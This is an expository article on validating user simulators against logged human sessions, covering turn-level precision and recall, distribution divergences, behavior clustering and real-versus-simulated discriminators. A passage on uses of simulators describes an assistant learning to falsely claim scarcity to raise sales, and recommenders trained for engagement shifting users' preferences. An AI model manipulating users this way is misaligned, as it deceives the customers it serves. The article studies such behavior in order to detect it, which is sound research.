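# Validating User Simulators Against Logged Human Behavior

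## What is a user simulator, and what is it validated for?

A user simulator is a program that imitates a person's actions or messages in an interactive system, such as a search engine, a recommender or a chatbot. Developers let it interact with the system in place of a person, often thousands of times. Researchers began simulating users of search systems in the 1970s and users of dialogue systems a few decades later (Bernard and Balog, 2024, *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*).

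In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) point out that recruiting people for a study is expensive, and that a participant who repeats an experiment has already learned from the first round. Live experiments on a running service avoid recruitment but are limited by the traffic the service can spare. A simulator is attractive because it can supply as many interactions as a developer will pay to compute, under conditions the developer controls. Validation tries to determine whether those interactions reveal anything about real people.

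Balog and Zhai define user simulation in terms of a task *T*, a system *S* and information about the user, *U*. The goal is an agent that can simulate every action this user might take when attempting *T* with *S*. Formally, the simulator is a function from a state to an action, where the state includes *T*, *S*, *U* and the history of the interaction so far. Including *S* matters because people act differently with different systems, and data from a single system can't show how changing *S* affects their actions.

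### One shopping session

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) created *ConvApparel*, a Google dataset, by paying people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with an automated assistant, which answered each message with text and a row of products. In one conversation, the user asked for comfortable sneakers for everyday walking and liked the burgundy ones. The user then noticed that most of them were women's styles, asked about men's sizes, and chose a pair.

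A session is one complete interaction, from the opening request to the last message. The assistant's policy is the rule by which it chooses its words and products, given everything that has happened so far. A log is a record of many sessions, and this one contains 4,146 conversations with 897 people. The logging policy is the policy the assistant followed while the log was being recorded.

Suppose a shop with such a log wants a new assistant that asks several questions before it shows any shoes. This new rule is the target policy, and the shop wants to know how customers will react to it before any of them encounter it. The log holds no sessions with the new assistant, so a simulator would have to supply the customer's side of the conversation.

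### How people build simulators

The most transparent simulators are written largely by hand. In an agenda-based simulator, the simulated shopper starts with a goal that the assistant cannot see (men's sneakers, burgundy, under $80) and a stack of things to say. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) describes how the shopper takes the next one from the top of the stack, events in the conversation can push new ones onto it, and the dialogue ends when the stack is empty. If the assistant misunderstands a request, the simulator can push a replacement. People often call these simulators rule-based, though they can also use probabilities estimated from real data. Their behavior is easy to inspect and adjust, but according to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), someone has to know the domain and the task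 well enough to write the model of the interaction.

Statistical simulators take more of their behavior from recorded dialogues. The simplest is the bigram model, which uses a log to estimate the probability of each user action given only the system action just before it, *P*(user action | last system action). *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) shows that this model can produce replies that suit each question but are inconsistent with one another. For example, a simulated traveler may say he is flying from New York and then give New York as his destination. Later models added an explicit goal and a memory of what the user had already said.

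Users of a recommender or a search page mostly click, so a simulator there can be a model that predicts clicks. Given the items on the screen and the user's past choices, the model assigns a probability to each possible choice. Sampling from those probabilities step by step produces a simulated visit. Engineers already train such models to rank items. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites a line of work that also uses such models in place of users when training a recommender.

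Since the arrival of large language models, developers have usually simulated users by prompting a model to play one. The prompt contains a goal and some instructions, such as to be brief or to leave if annoyed. Developers can also add excerpts from real conversations as examples, or fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on what real users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning, starting from about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, to train models to produce the human side. It argues that a model trained to be a good assistant makes a poor user, because it writes tidy, complete, cooperative messages and real users often do not. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists other faults of assistants prompted to play users, including sycophancy, low diversity and a persona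 that drifts during the conversation.

The choice of simulator alone can change an assistant's score. When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and math problems, it scored 74.6% when a prompted assistant played the user and 57.4% when their fine-tuned model did, a drop of 17 points. Learning which score is closer to the truth would require people to attempt the same problems with GPT-4o's help.

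Most of these designs keep the user's tastes fixed, but simulators with preference dynamics let them change. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a user at time *t* has a preference vector *u<sub>t</sub>*, an item is a vector *x*, and the value of the item to the user is the product *u<sub>t</sub>*ᵀ*x*. The recommender shows a list, the user chooses from it, and the user's internal state then changes depending on what the list contained. Researchers had usually specified this change by hand, but Carroll and colleagues trained a network to infer it from histories of lists and choices. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, they had to assume a known rule linking preferences to choices. They tested the method on artificial users whose true dynamics came from an earlier theoretical model, so their success shows that the method can recover dynamics of a known kind but is not yet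 evidence about how real tastes change.

### Three uses, three kinds of accuracy

*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) gives simulators two main roles, evaluating systems and generating data to train them. Researchers such as Carroll and colleagues also use simulators to find out, before deployment, whether a policy would learn to manipulate its users.

To compare two shopping assistants, a developer needs scores that come out right. Bernard and Balog state the condition formally. Let *M*(*CA*, *U*) be the performance of a conversational agent *CA* with real users *U*, and *M*(*CA*, *U*\*) its performance with simulated ones. The simulator is good enough if

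|*M*(*CA*, *U*) − *M*(*CA*, *U*\*)| ≤ ε,

where the developer chooses the tolerance ε. Often the correct order is sufficient, but order alone can hide a good deal. In their example two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, another 0.15 and 0.25. Both put the agents in the right order, and only the latter gives a fair idea of how little separates them. Nothing in the condition requires the simulated users to be lifelike. A shopper that writes stilted English could still serve, as long as the stiltedness does not help one assistant more than the other.

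Training a policy places different demands on a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions over many sessions and keeps those that earn reward. Logs are seldom large enough for this. Schatzmann and colleagues mention a dialogue model with around 10<sup>87</sup> possible states at a time when a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulator can supply the missing sessions, and for this purpose Bernard and Balog want its behavior to be as close as possible to that of real users in each situation. Average closeness is a weak safeguard because a learner tends to find the situations in which the simulator's errors increase its reward. For example, Schatzmann and colleagues report that flight-booking systems trained on simulated travelers learned to ask for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once, because the simulated travelers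 patiently answered everything, which real callers would be less willing to do.

The effect also appears with language models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a role-playing model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no detectable improvement. The copy trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

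A more lifelike simulator can be less accurate at reproducing users' success rate. Bernard and Balog ranked simulators on five sets of dialogues, once by how closely their behavior resembled that of the reference users and once by how well they reproduced the success rate. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. In one case, the simulator with the more realistic dialogues missed the success rate by 0.80, while a less realistic one missed it by 0.20. The experiment is small and partly artificial, since a formula with hand-picked weights determined which dialogues counted as successes. It gives little idea how often this mismatch between the rankings occurs.

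*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator that best recovered a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that most resembled the users, either across the whole population or in individual sessions.

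For studying manipulation, a third requirement is that simulated users react to manipulative tactics as people do. A manipulative policy raises its score by changing users' beliefs, preferences or choices in ways they would not endorse. For example, a shopping assistant rewarded for sales might learn to claim falsely that only one pair is left. To find out whether a training method leads to such behavior, a researcher can train the assistant on simulated shoppers and watch what it does. The result depends on how those shoppers react to a false claim. If they are harder to fool than people, the assistant gains nothing by lying and the method looks safe. If they are more gullible, the assistant may learn to lie when it would not with real customers. Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove their simulated users' preferences toward a single point,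 and that a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. Both findings depend on how the simulated users' preferences were modeled to change.

Data on this kind of reaction are scarce. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) criticizes earlier research for relying on simulated or debate-style persuasion, or on measures not shown to correlate with actual changes in human belief. Even a simulator that ranks sneaker assistants perfectly could be useless for predicting this reaction if none of the assistants in its data ever lied.

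We can therefore judge a simulator's validity only for a specific purpose. Balog and Zhai stress that a simulation need not be perfect to be useful. A simulator used to choose between two assistants can be wrong about many things that do not affect the choice.

### What the tests can reach

*A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) starts from the use of simulators to train systems and derives two requirements. A good measure should assess how well the simulation fits the statistics of the original data, and it should favor simulators from which a system learns efficient strategies. The full list also includes predicting how a system will perform with real users, even when a different system collected the data, and generating dialogues that the data do not contain. These aims can conflict. Several common measures of fit lower a simulator's score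 whenever it produces something absent from the log, although producing new but believable behavior is a large part of a simulator's purpose.

Balog and Zhai sort the available tests into four approaches:

- Run the same system with real and with simulated users and compare its performance. They regard this as the ultimate test.
- Compare the behavior itself in aggregate, for instance the length of sessions or how often users reject a recommendation.
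- Ask human judges to rate the simulated messages, or to guess which of two conversations involved a real person.
- Write automated tests with a known right answer. A tester might pair an intact shopping assistant with one whose product search someone has deliberately crippled; the simulator passes if the intact one scores higher with it.

Comparing aggregate behavior is the approach that uses logs most directly. Schatzmann and colleagues note that the simulator must talk to a system with the same strategy as the one that recorded the real dialogues, because otherwise a difference between the two sets of sessions might come from the system rather than the users. The result therefore applies only to that strategy. They also warn in the same survey that a model which predicts recorded dialogues well may still respond unreasonably to a new strategy, and trying out new strategies is the reason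 for building the model.

The central difficulty in validating simulators against logs is that the logs record how people behaved toward one system, while developers want the simulator for another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor has to handle histories that only the new recommender would produce, and they are hopeful mainly when the data come from many different policies. Meshi and colleagues sent about a fifth of their shopping tasks to a deliberately unhelpful assistant to record how the same population of shoppers reacts when the system changes.

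## Do simulated sessions have the same statistics as real ones?

The most direct way to use a log is to check a simulator one reply at a time. A tester gives the simulator a recorded session up to a certain point and compares its next action with the user's. The tester can also let the simulator run many sessions to the end and compare them, as a group, with the real ones. A simulator can do well on one test and badly on the other.

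### Single replies

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, proposed scoring individual replies by precision and recall. One reply can contain several actions. In their sample dialogue a traveler wants to fly from Boston, but the booking system hears "Oslo", repeats the wrong city and asks for the destination. The traveler responds with two actions: he says no, and he gives Boston as the origin again. The scores are

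precision = matching actions ÷ all actions in the simulated reply,

recall = matching actions ÷ all actions in the real reply.

Suppose a simulated traveler says no, repeats Boston and names a destination. Two of these three actions match the real traveler's, so precision is 67%. Recall is 100%, because the simulated reply includes both of the real traveler's actions. If the simulated traveler only says no, precision is 100% and recall is 50%.

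Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested three user models on 697 dialogues from four travel-booking systems, using 90% of the dialogues to fit the models and the rest to test them. The bigram model uses only the system's last action. The Levin model allows only expected kinds of answer. When the system asks for a date, for example, the model uses the probability that the user gives the date and the probability that the user volunteers other details. The Pietquin model also takes the user's goal into account. The models scored as follows on the test dialogues.

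| User model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Levin | 38.0% | 31.6% |
| Pietquin | 40.2% | 33.4% |

The more detailed models do better, but it is hard to say whether 40% is good. No simulator could reach 100%, because two people in the same situation often do different things. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2006), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, imagine a point in the dialogue where 90% of users give their city of origin and 10% ask for help. A simulator that reproduces these proportions exactly will agree with the real user 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while one that always gives the city will agree 90% of the time. The simulator that never asks for help therefore scores higher, even though it is the less accurate copy of how users behave.

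Perplexity, which Georgila and colleagues also report, works better in this example. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the simulator gave to the actions real users took, and lower is better. The perfect copy gets about 1.4, and the simulator that never asks for help gets infinity because it gave zero probability to something users do. Perplexity is easy to compute for a model that picks from a fixed list of actions and harder for one that writes free text.

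For search engines, this test usually means predicting the next query. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) collected 160 real sessions from CORE, a search engine for academic papers. For 70 of them, simulators had to give ten ranked guesses at the withheld last query. Three teams submitted 62 sets of guesses. One score measures how close the guesses are in meaning to the real query, and another measures how many of their top ten search results match those of the real query.

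A rule-based simulator that stayed close to the original wording did best on shared results, but its guesses were nearly identical. Kruff and colleagues therefore added a score that rewards good guesses near the top of the list and multiplies the total by one minus the average overlap among the guesses. The rule-based simulator does relatively worse on this score, and large language models do relatively better because their guesses vary more. Allowing ten guesses accounts for the several things a user could reasonably have typed, which a comparison with one logged reply does not.

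### When the simulator continues from its own replies

In all these tests, the simulator starts from a history that a real user produced. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier replies. If a simulated shopper makes an odd remark at the third turn, the assistant answers it, and by the fourth turn the conversation may be unlike anything in the log. Researchers who train programs by imitation call this problem covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a small deviation leads the program into unfamiliar situations, where it becomes less accurate and deviates further.

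*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) puts the total error over *T* steps at the order of *T*²ε, and a short calculation shows where the square comes from. Let ε be the probability of an unrealistic reply when the history is real. If a tester restored the real history after every reply, a session of *T* replies would contain ε*T* unrealistic ones on average. Without that correction, a first slip at reply *t* can spoil all the replies from there to the end, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 bad replies. Adding up over every place where the first slip could happen gives at most

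ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

With ε at 5% and ten replies, the simulator averages 0.5 bad replies with correction and up to 2.75 without it. The 2.75 figure is a worst case, since a simulated shopper can give one strange reply and then return to normal ones.

Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, compared simulators with 5,274 real browsing sessions from a large East Asian online marketplace. One simulator, trained to imitate logged actions, clicked far less often than real shoppers (a click-through rate of 2.5%, against 9.1%) and had longer sessions (17.7 steps on average, against 13.5). Tang and colleagues blame the training method, which teaches the simulator to match each action separately but not to match the overall amount of clicking.

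In the same comparison, Agent4Rec, which prompts a language model to act as a shopper, failed in the opposite way. It had the highest hit rate, a measure of how often a simulator picks items that the real shopper also picked, largely because it picked so many items. Its add-to-cart rate was 55%, compared with 16% for real shoppers, but its average session length of 14.4 steps was close to the real figure.

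Simulated sessions can also look realistic when the individual replies are inaccurate. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) found that fine-tuned models learned to browse, compare products and leave in patterns resembling those of real shoppers, but still predicted individual actions poorly. The paper suggests that such models may already be useful for usability testing, where overall plausibility is enough. It describes them as too unreliable for predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a site to different users and small differences can change the conclusion.

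### Comparing whole sessions

To compare simulated and real sessions as groups, a tester calculates the same statistics for both. Schatzmann and colleagues used three kinds in their 2005 experiment. Some described size, such as the number of turns in a dialogue and the number of actions in a turn. Others described style, such as how often the user provided or repeated information. The rest described success, measured by how often users completed a booking and how long it took them.

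The researchers had no access to the four original booking systems, so they built a new one that behaved like an average of the four, and each user model held 150 dialogues with it. To allow for the change of system, they calculated each statistic separately for the four real systems and used the range of the four results as a target. A simulated figure inside that range differed from each real system's figure by no more than the real figures could differ from each other. The range is an early kind of human baseline, which is the score from comparing one group of real users with another, although here the groups also used different systems.

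The bigram model failed by almost every measure. Its simulated travelers talked too much within each turn and were so uncooperative that the system ended the dialogue before booking anything. The other two models did much better. The Pietquin model's average dialogue length was within two turns of the real average, and the Levin model's was inside the target range. Both also nearly matched the real spread in the number of actions per turn.

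However, all three models produced too narrow a spread of dialogue lengths, with too few very long dialogues. The simulated travelers also produced too few utterances that the system could not interpret. Many real travelers made requests the system could not handle, such as asking for a window seat or rental-car insurance, and it often failed to interpret them.

The simulated travelers who used the two better models completed their flight bookings more often than real ones did, but took longer. One explanation is that real travelers are more likely to hang up when the dialogue is going slowly. Another, from Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, is that real users may be a mix of a few experts, who finish quickly and successfully, and many novices, who have long dialogues and fail. None of the three models distinguished between experts and novices. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is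 right, and each would require a different change to the models.

They also point out that cheating would be easy. If real dialogues last *n* turns on average, a developer can make the simulated user hang up after exactly *n* turns, and the average length will match even if the dialogues are nonsense. They recommend using many statistics, so that it is hard to build a model that matches them all, but add that even a simulator that did might not be realistic.

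### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Averages are a poor basis for comparison because very different sets of sessions can have the same average. Suppose half of real shopping sessions last 2 turns, because the shopper gives up, and the other half last 10, while every simulated session lasts 6. Both sets average 6 turns, but no simulated session matches a real one in length.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the whole spread. Let *F*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) be the share of real sessions that last at most *x* turns, and *F*<sub>sim</sub>(*x*) the same share for simulated sessions. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

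*D* = max<sub>*x*</sub> |*F*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>sim</sub>(*x*)|.

In the example, half of the real sessions and none of the simulated ones have ended by turn 2, which makes a gap of 0.5. At turn 6 all the simulated sessions have ended and still only half of the real ones, so the gap is again 0.5. It is never larger, and *D* = 0.5. Identical distributions have *D* = 0, and the maximum is 1. (The Cramér–von Mises divergence combines the squared gaps over the whole range instead of taking the largest.)

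The KS statistic needs quantities that have an order, such as lengths or prices. For kinds of behavior, which have none, researchers usually compare the share of sessions in each category. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real sessions in category *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)).

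The forward divergence, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), where *P* is the distribution of real behavior and *Q* of simulated behavior, is large when the simulator rarely does something that real users do often. The backward divergence, KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), is large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. If half of real users are terse and half are chatty, but only 10% of simulated users are terse, the forward divergence is 0.51 and the backward divergence is 0.37.

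KL divergence has an awkward property. If real users do something that the simulator never does, the forward divergence is infinite, however rare the behavior is. Researchers avoid this by adding a constant to every category, but the result then depends partly on the constant. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence doesn't have this problem, because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

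JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that don't overlap. For the terse and chatty users, it is 0.10.

These measures can give different results on the same data. When each session length is its own category, the JS divergence in the shopping example is at its maximum, because no simulated session has the same length as a real one. It would be just as large if every simulated session lasted 600 turns. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the lengths are. It is the average number of turns by which the simulated session lengths would have to change to make the two distributions equal. That is 4 turns in the example and 594 if every simulated session lasts 600.

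### From conversations to clusters of behavior

Many of the differences that matter in a conversation are harder to count than turns, such as whether a user explains everything at once or reacts to a mistake by correcting it. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) developed a way to sort such behavior into categories and then calculate the divergence between real and simulated users.

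The study started from 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model had summarized what each user was trying to achieve. A simulator received this goal and pursued it in a new conversation with an assistant, so each real conversation had a simulated counterpart.

A language model then described the user's behavior in every conversation, real and simulated. The descriptions cover six facets: how the user makes requests, how he responds to the assistant, what background he gives and when, his communication style, and the function of each message according to two standard labeling schemes. The model had to leave out the topic, for example by writing "the target artifact" instead of naming a program or an essay.

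Next, an embedding model converted each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. The *k*-means clustering algorithm then sorted the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups. *P* is the distribution of real conversations across these groups, and *Q* is the distribution of simulated ones.

To check whether the groups were meaningful, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Changing the clustering method or the number of groups hardly changed the ranking of the simulators.

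The human baseline is the divergence between two sets of real users, with each conversation matched to one by a different user who had a similar goal. It was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, and none of the 24 simulators tested came close. The table gives JS divergences for some of the simulators, along with results from a variant that embeds the raw conversations instead of the descriptions.

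| User | Coding, behavior | Coding, raw text | Writing, behavior | Writing, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.028 | – | 0.020 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.319 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.247 | 0.046 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.054 | 0.479 | 0.282 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.170 | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.042 | 0.613 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.149 | 0.660 | 0.414 |

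The best simulators are at about 0.25 on coding, roughly nine times the human baseline. The gap is larger on writing for every simulator. UserLM-8b, a model fine-tuned by Naous and colleagues, has the smallest gap on writing, but its training data included WildChat, so it may have been trained on some of the test conversations. Larger models are not reliably better.

The simulators also resembled one another, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons. Using several models may therefore add less variety to the simulated users than expected. Some combinations helped a little. For example, drawing each conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the coding divergence to 0.226.

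The raw-text columns show how much the choice of features matters. On coding tasks, most simulators look nearly indistinguishable from real users in these columns, mainly because the experimenters gave each simulated conversation the same goal as a real one. If a real user wanted help with a sorting program, both conversations are full of the same technical words. An embedding of the raw text picks up this shared subject matter, and how users behave has little effect on it. On writing tasks, the raw text hid less of the gap between simulated and real users.

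Comparing raw text instead of behavior descriptions also changed the ranking of the simulators. On coding, UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' messages, had the worst raw-text score of all 24, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the best. With behavior descriptions, UserLM-8b scored clearly better than Claude Haiku 4.5. A method that finds a larger gap is not necessarily better, since careless descriptions could create differences that do not exist. The best evidence against that here is the low divergence between two groups of real users.

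Human baselines are also necessary because the normal amount of variation differs between features. When Mehri and colleagues used only one of the two labeling schemes, which assigns labels such as "inform" and "request" to each message, the divergence between two groups of real coders was 0.32. That is more than the best simulators scored on all six facets together. Without the baseline, a tester might take 0.32 as evidence of a poor simulator.

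A weakness of the baseline is that the real users in both groups were talking to ChatGPT, whereas the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the change of assistant. Measuring how much would require real people to attempt the same tasks with Qwen3.5.

### How simulated users differ

A single divergence shows how large the gap is but gives little idea of what to fix. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, break it down with a framework called realsim, which compares real and simulated users along eight dimensions:

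- two concern what users do in the conversation: their intent (what they ask for) and their feedback to the chatbot;
- three concern what they bring to it: emotion, identity (what they reveal about themselves) and knowledge;
- three concern the text they write: length, linguistic features such as readability, and errors.

Liu and colleagues compare categorical dimensions, such as intent and feedback, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. They use the Wasserstein distance for numbers of turns, words and errors. Their data are about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from cybersecurity to songwriting. They tested seven simulators: UserLM, and three general-purpose models that each played both "a human user" and a more specific persona written for the task, such as an adult just diagnosed with type 2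 diabetes.

The simulated users were mostly easier to deal with than real ones. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The prompted models also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, and most made fewer grammatical errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot may look better with such users than with people. That is plausible, but they did not measure how the chatbot performed with each group.

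Describing the simulated user in more detail increased its distance from real users on the identity dimension. GPT-4o-mini's distance rose from 50 with the generic persona to 78 with the specific one, and the other two models had similar increases. For example, a model whose instructions contain a diabetes diagnosis tends to mention it when asking for a meal plan, although a real person with diabetes may never do so.

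GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, exactly the same as real users. However, the distributions of conversation length still differed, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.91 turns, and the simulated users wrote nearly three times as many words. The experimental rules helped bring the lengths together. The researchers selected real conversations with at least four turns, prevented simulated users from leaving before turn 4, and stopped every simulation after turn 10.

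UserLM was the closest to real users on most dimensions, though it again had an advantage because many of the real conversations came from WildChat. But its vocabulary was much less varied than real users', while the prompted models' vocabulary was more varied. Its messages were short partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice and rejected any message longer than 25 words.

Mehri and colleagues also found differences when they compared clusters of mostly real and mostly simulated coding conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse users who simply issue commands, and it added friendliness and thanks that real users seldom offer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) divided each user's task into smaller goals and recorded when the user mentioned each one. Real users needed a median of 34 words per goal, 40% fewer than any simulator.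 They revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while assistants prompted to play the user revealed much more. Tests with these simulated users would give little evidence of whether a chatbot is good at asking for missing information.

### What matching statistics can miss

A simulator can match each statistic separately and still get the relationship between them wrong. Suppose half of a shop's real sessions are short and half are long, and all the short sessions but none of the long ones end in a purchase, because the customers in the short sessions know what they want. In the simulated sessions, only the long ones end in a purchase. Tests of session length or purchase rate alone would show zero divergence, but a developer who relied on this simulator would be wrong about which customers buy. The novices and experts that Schatzmann, Georgila and Young suspected in their data would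 produce this kind of pattern.

Across all 16 domains combined, UserLM expressed emotions in nearly the same proportions as real users. But real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this variation. Of the seven simulators, it had the lowest correlation with real users in how emotion varied across domains.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged simulated users and checked whether the scores fell. In one test they cut conversations short, which gave users less chance to inspect the agent's work and ask for corrections. None of their population-level measures detected this, and some scores rose. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users did, so cutting it short brought its session length and mix of actions closer to the real figures. In another test they told simulated users to approve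 broken work. The mix of actions revealed this every time when all the users did it, but when only half did, the population-level scores distinguished the damaged group from the undamaged one no better than chance.

One remedy is to measure relationships directly. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much more likely a user is to give negative feedback after the agent makes an error than when it doesn't, and compare this difference between real and simulated sessions. A simulated user who complains at random will fail this test even with the right number of complaints. Zhou and colleagues also check whether each simulated user keeps the goals and requirements of the particular person it represents. Population statistics alone can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal.

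Nobody can check every relationship this way, because twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, and a log of 5,000 sessions leaves almost all of them empty. Mehri and colleagues instead merge the six facets into one description before clustering, so that a cluster can reflect a combination of behaviors. This loses detail: Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on coding is 0.246 for the merged descriptions but 0.550 for communication style alone. The divergence between two complete distributions can never be smaller than the divergence on one of their parts, so merging must remove much of the difference in style, and 0.25 probably understates the gap. Training a classifier to separate real from simulated sessions is another way to look for combinations that nobody thought to specify.

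All these results also depend on what the researchers chose to record, and the labels contain errors. When Liu and colleagues compared a language model's intent labels with their own, the model's average precision was 0.77 and its average recall was 0.88. Neither the six facets nor the eight dimensions include whether a user believed a false statement by the assistant, or whether the conversation changed what the user wanted.

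## Can a person or a trained classifier tell simulated sessions from real ones?

A statistical comparison can only reveal differences that someone thought to measure. To look for others, a tester can train a discriminator, a classifier that labels each session as real or simulated. The tester trains it on most of the sessions and holds back the rest to test its accuracy, because a large classifier can memorize its training examples. If half of the held-out sessions are real, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

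### What the accuracy implies

Let *P*(*s*) be the probability that a real user produces session *s*, and *Q*(*s*) the probability that the simulator does. The total variation distance, which Liu and colleagues used for categories such as intent, can also compare whole sessions:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|.

The total variation distance between simulated and real sessions is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if the two never produce the same session. It equals the largest difference in how often any yes-or-no property of a session occurs in the two distributions. If the distance is 0.10, no behavior's frequency can differ by more than 10 percentage points between simulated and real sessions.

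The best possible classifier would know both probabilities and label a session real whenever *P*(*s*) is larger than *Q*(*s*). With equal numbers of real and simulated sessions, its accuracy is

½ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*P*(*s*), *Q*(*s*)) = ½ + ½ TV(*P*, *Q*).

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, and *P* and *Q* each add up to 1. In the earlier example, half of real users are terse but only 10% of simulated ones are. The best classifier calls every terse user real and every chatty user simulated. It is right about 50% of the real users and 90% of the simulated ones, so its accuracy is 70%, and the total variation distance is 0.4.

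*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same result in terms of the classifier's error. An actual classifier may do worse than the best one, so its accuracy only sets a minimum for the distance. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 99% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.98, while an accuracy of 50% gives no useful lower bound. High accuracy on enough held-out sessions is strong evidence that simulated and real sessions differ, but low accuracy may mean only that the classifier was weak.

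The formula works only when the test set has equal numbers of real and simulated sessions. If 90% of the sessions are real, a classifier that always answers "real" is 90% accurate even though it can't tell the two apart. When the numbers are unequal, the tester can measure accuracy on real and simulated sessions separately, add the two and subtract 1. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which matters when the test set is small.

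### What trained discriminators detect

Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators of the shoppers in *ConvApparel*. The first was a language model with a prompt, the second also received similar real conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, as the discriminator. Their data were 4,146 human and 3,549 simulated conversations, and they held back a fifth for testing.

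The discriminator labeled conversations with 57% accuracy when it was only prompted, compared with about 54% for answering "human" every time. After fine-tuning on labeled conversations, the same model reached 99%. A tester who used only the prompted version might have concluded that the simulators were nearly indistinguishable from people.

A much simpler classifier, which only counted single words and pairs of adjacent words, reached 92%, so most of the simulated conversations were recognizable from these counts alone.

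Meshi and colleagues also use the discriminator to score human-likeness, the probability it assigns to a conversation being human. The score averaged 0.004 over all three simulators. Scores this close to zero are of little use for ranking simulators, even though the two that used real conversations matched shoppers' statistics better than the prompted one.

To compare the simulators' faults, they trained one discriminator on the prompted simulator and another on the fine-tuned one, and tested each on both.

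| Discriminator trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Simulated conversations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | Prompted simulator | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Prompted simulator | 97.8% | 96.4% |

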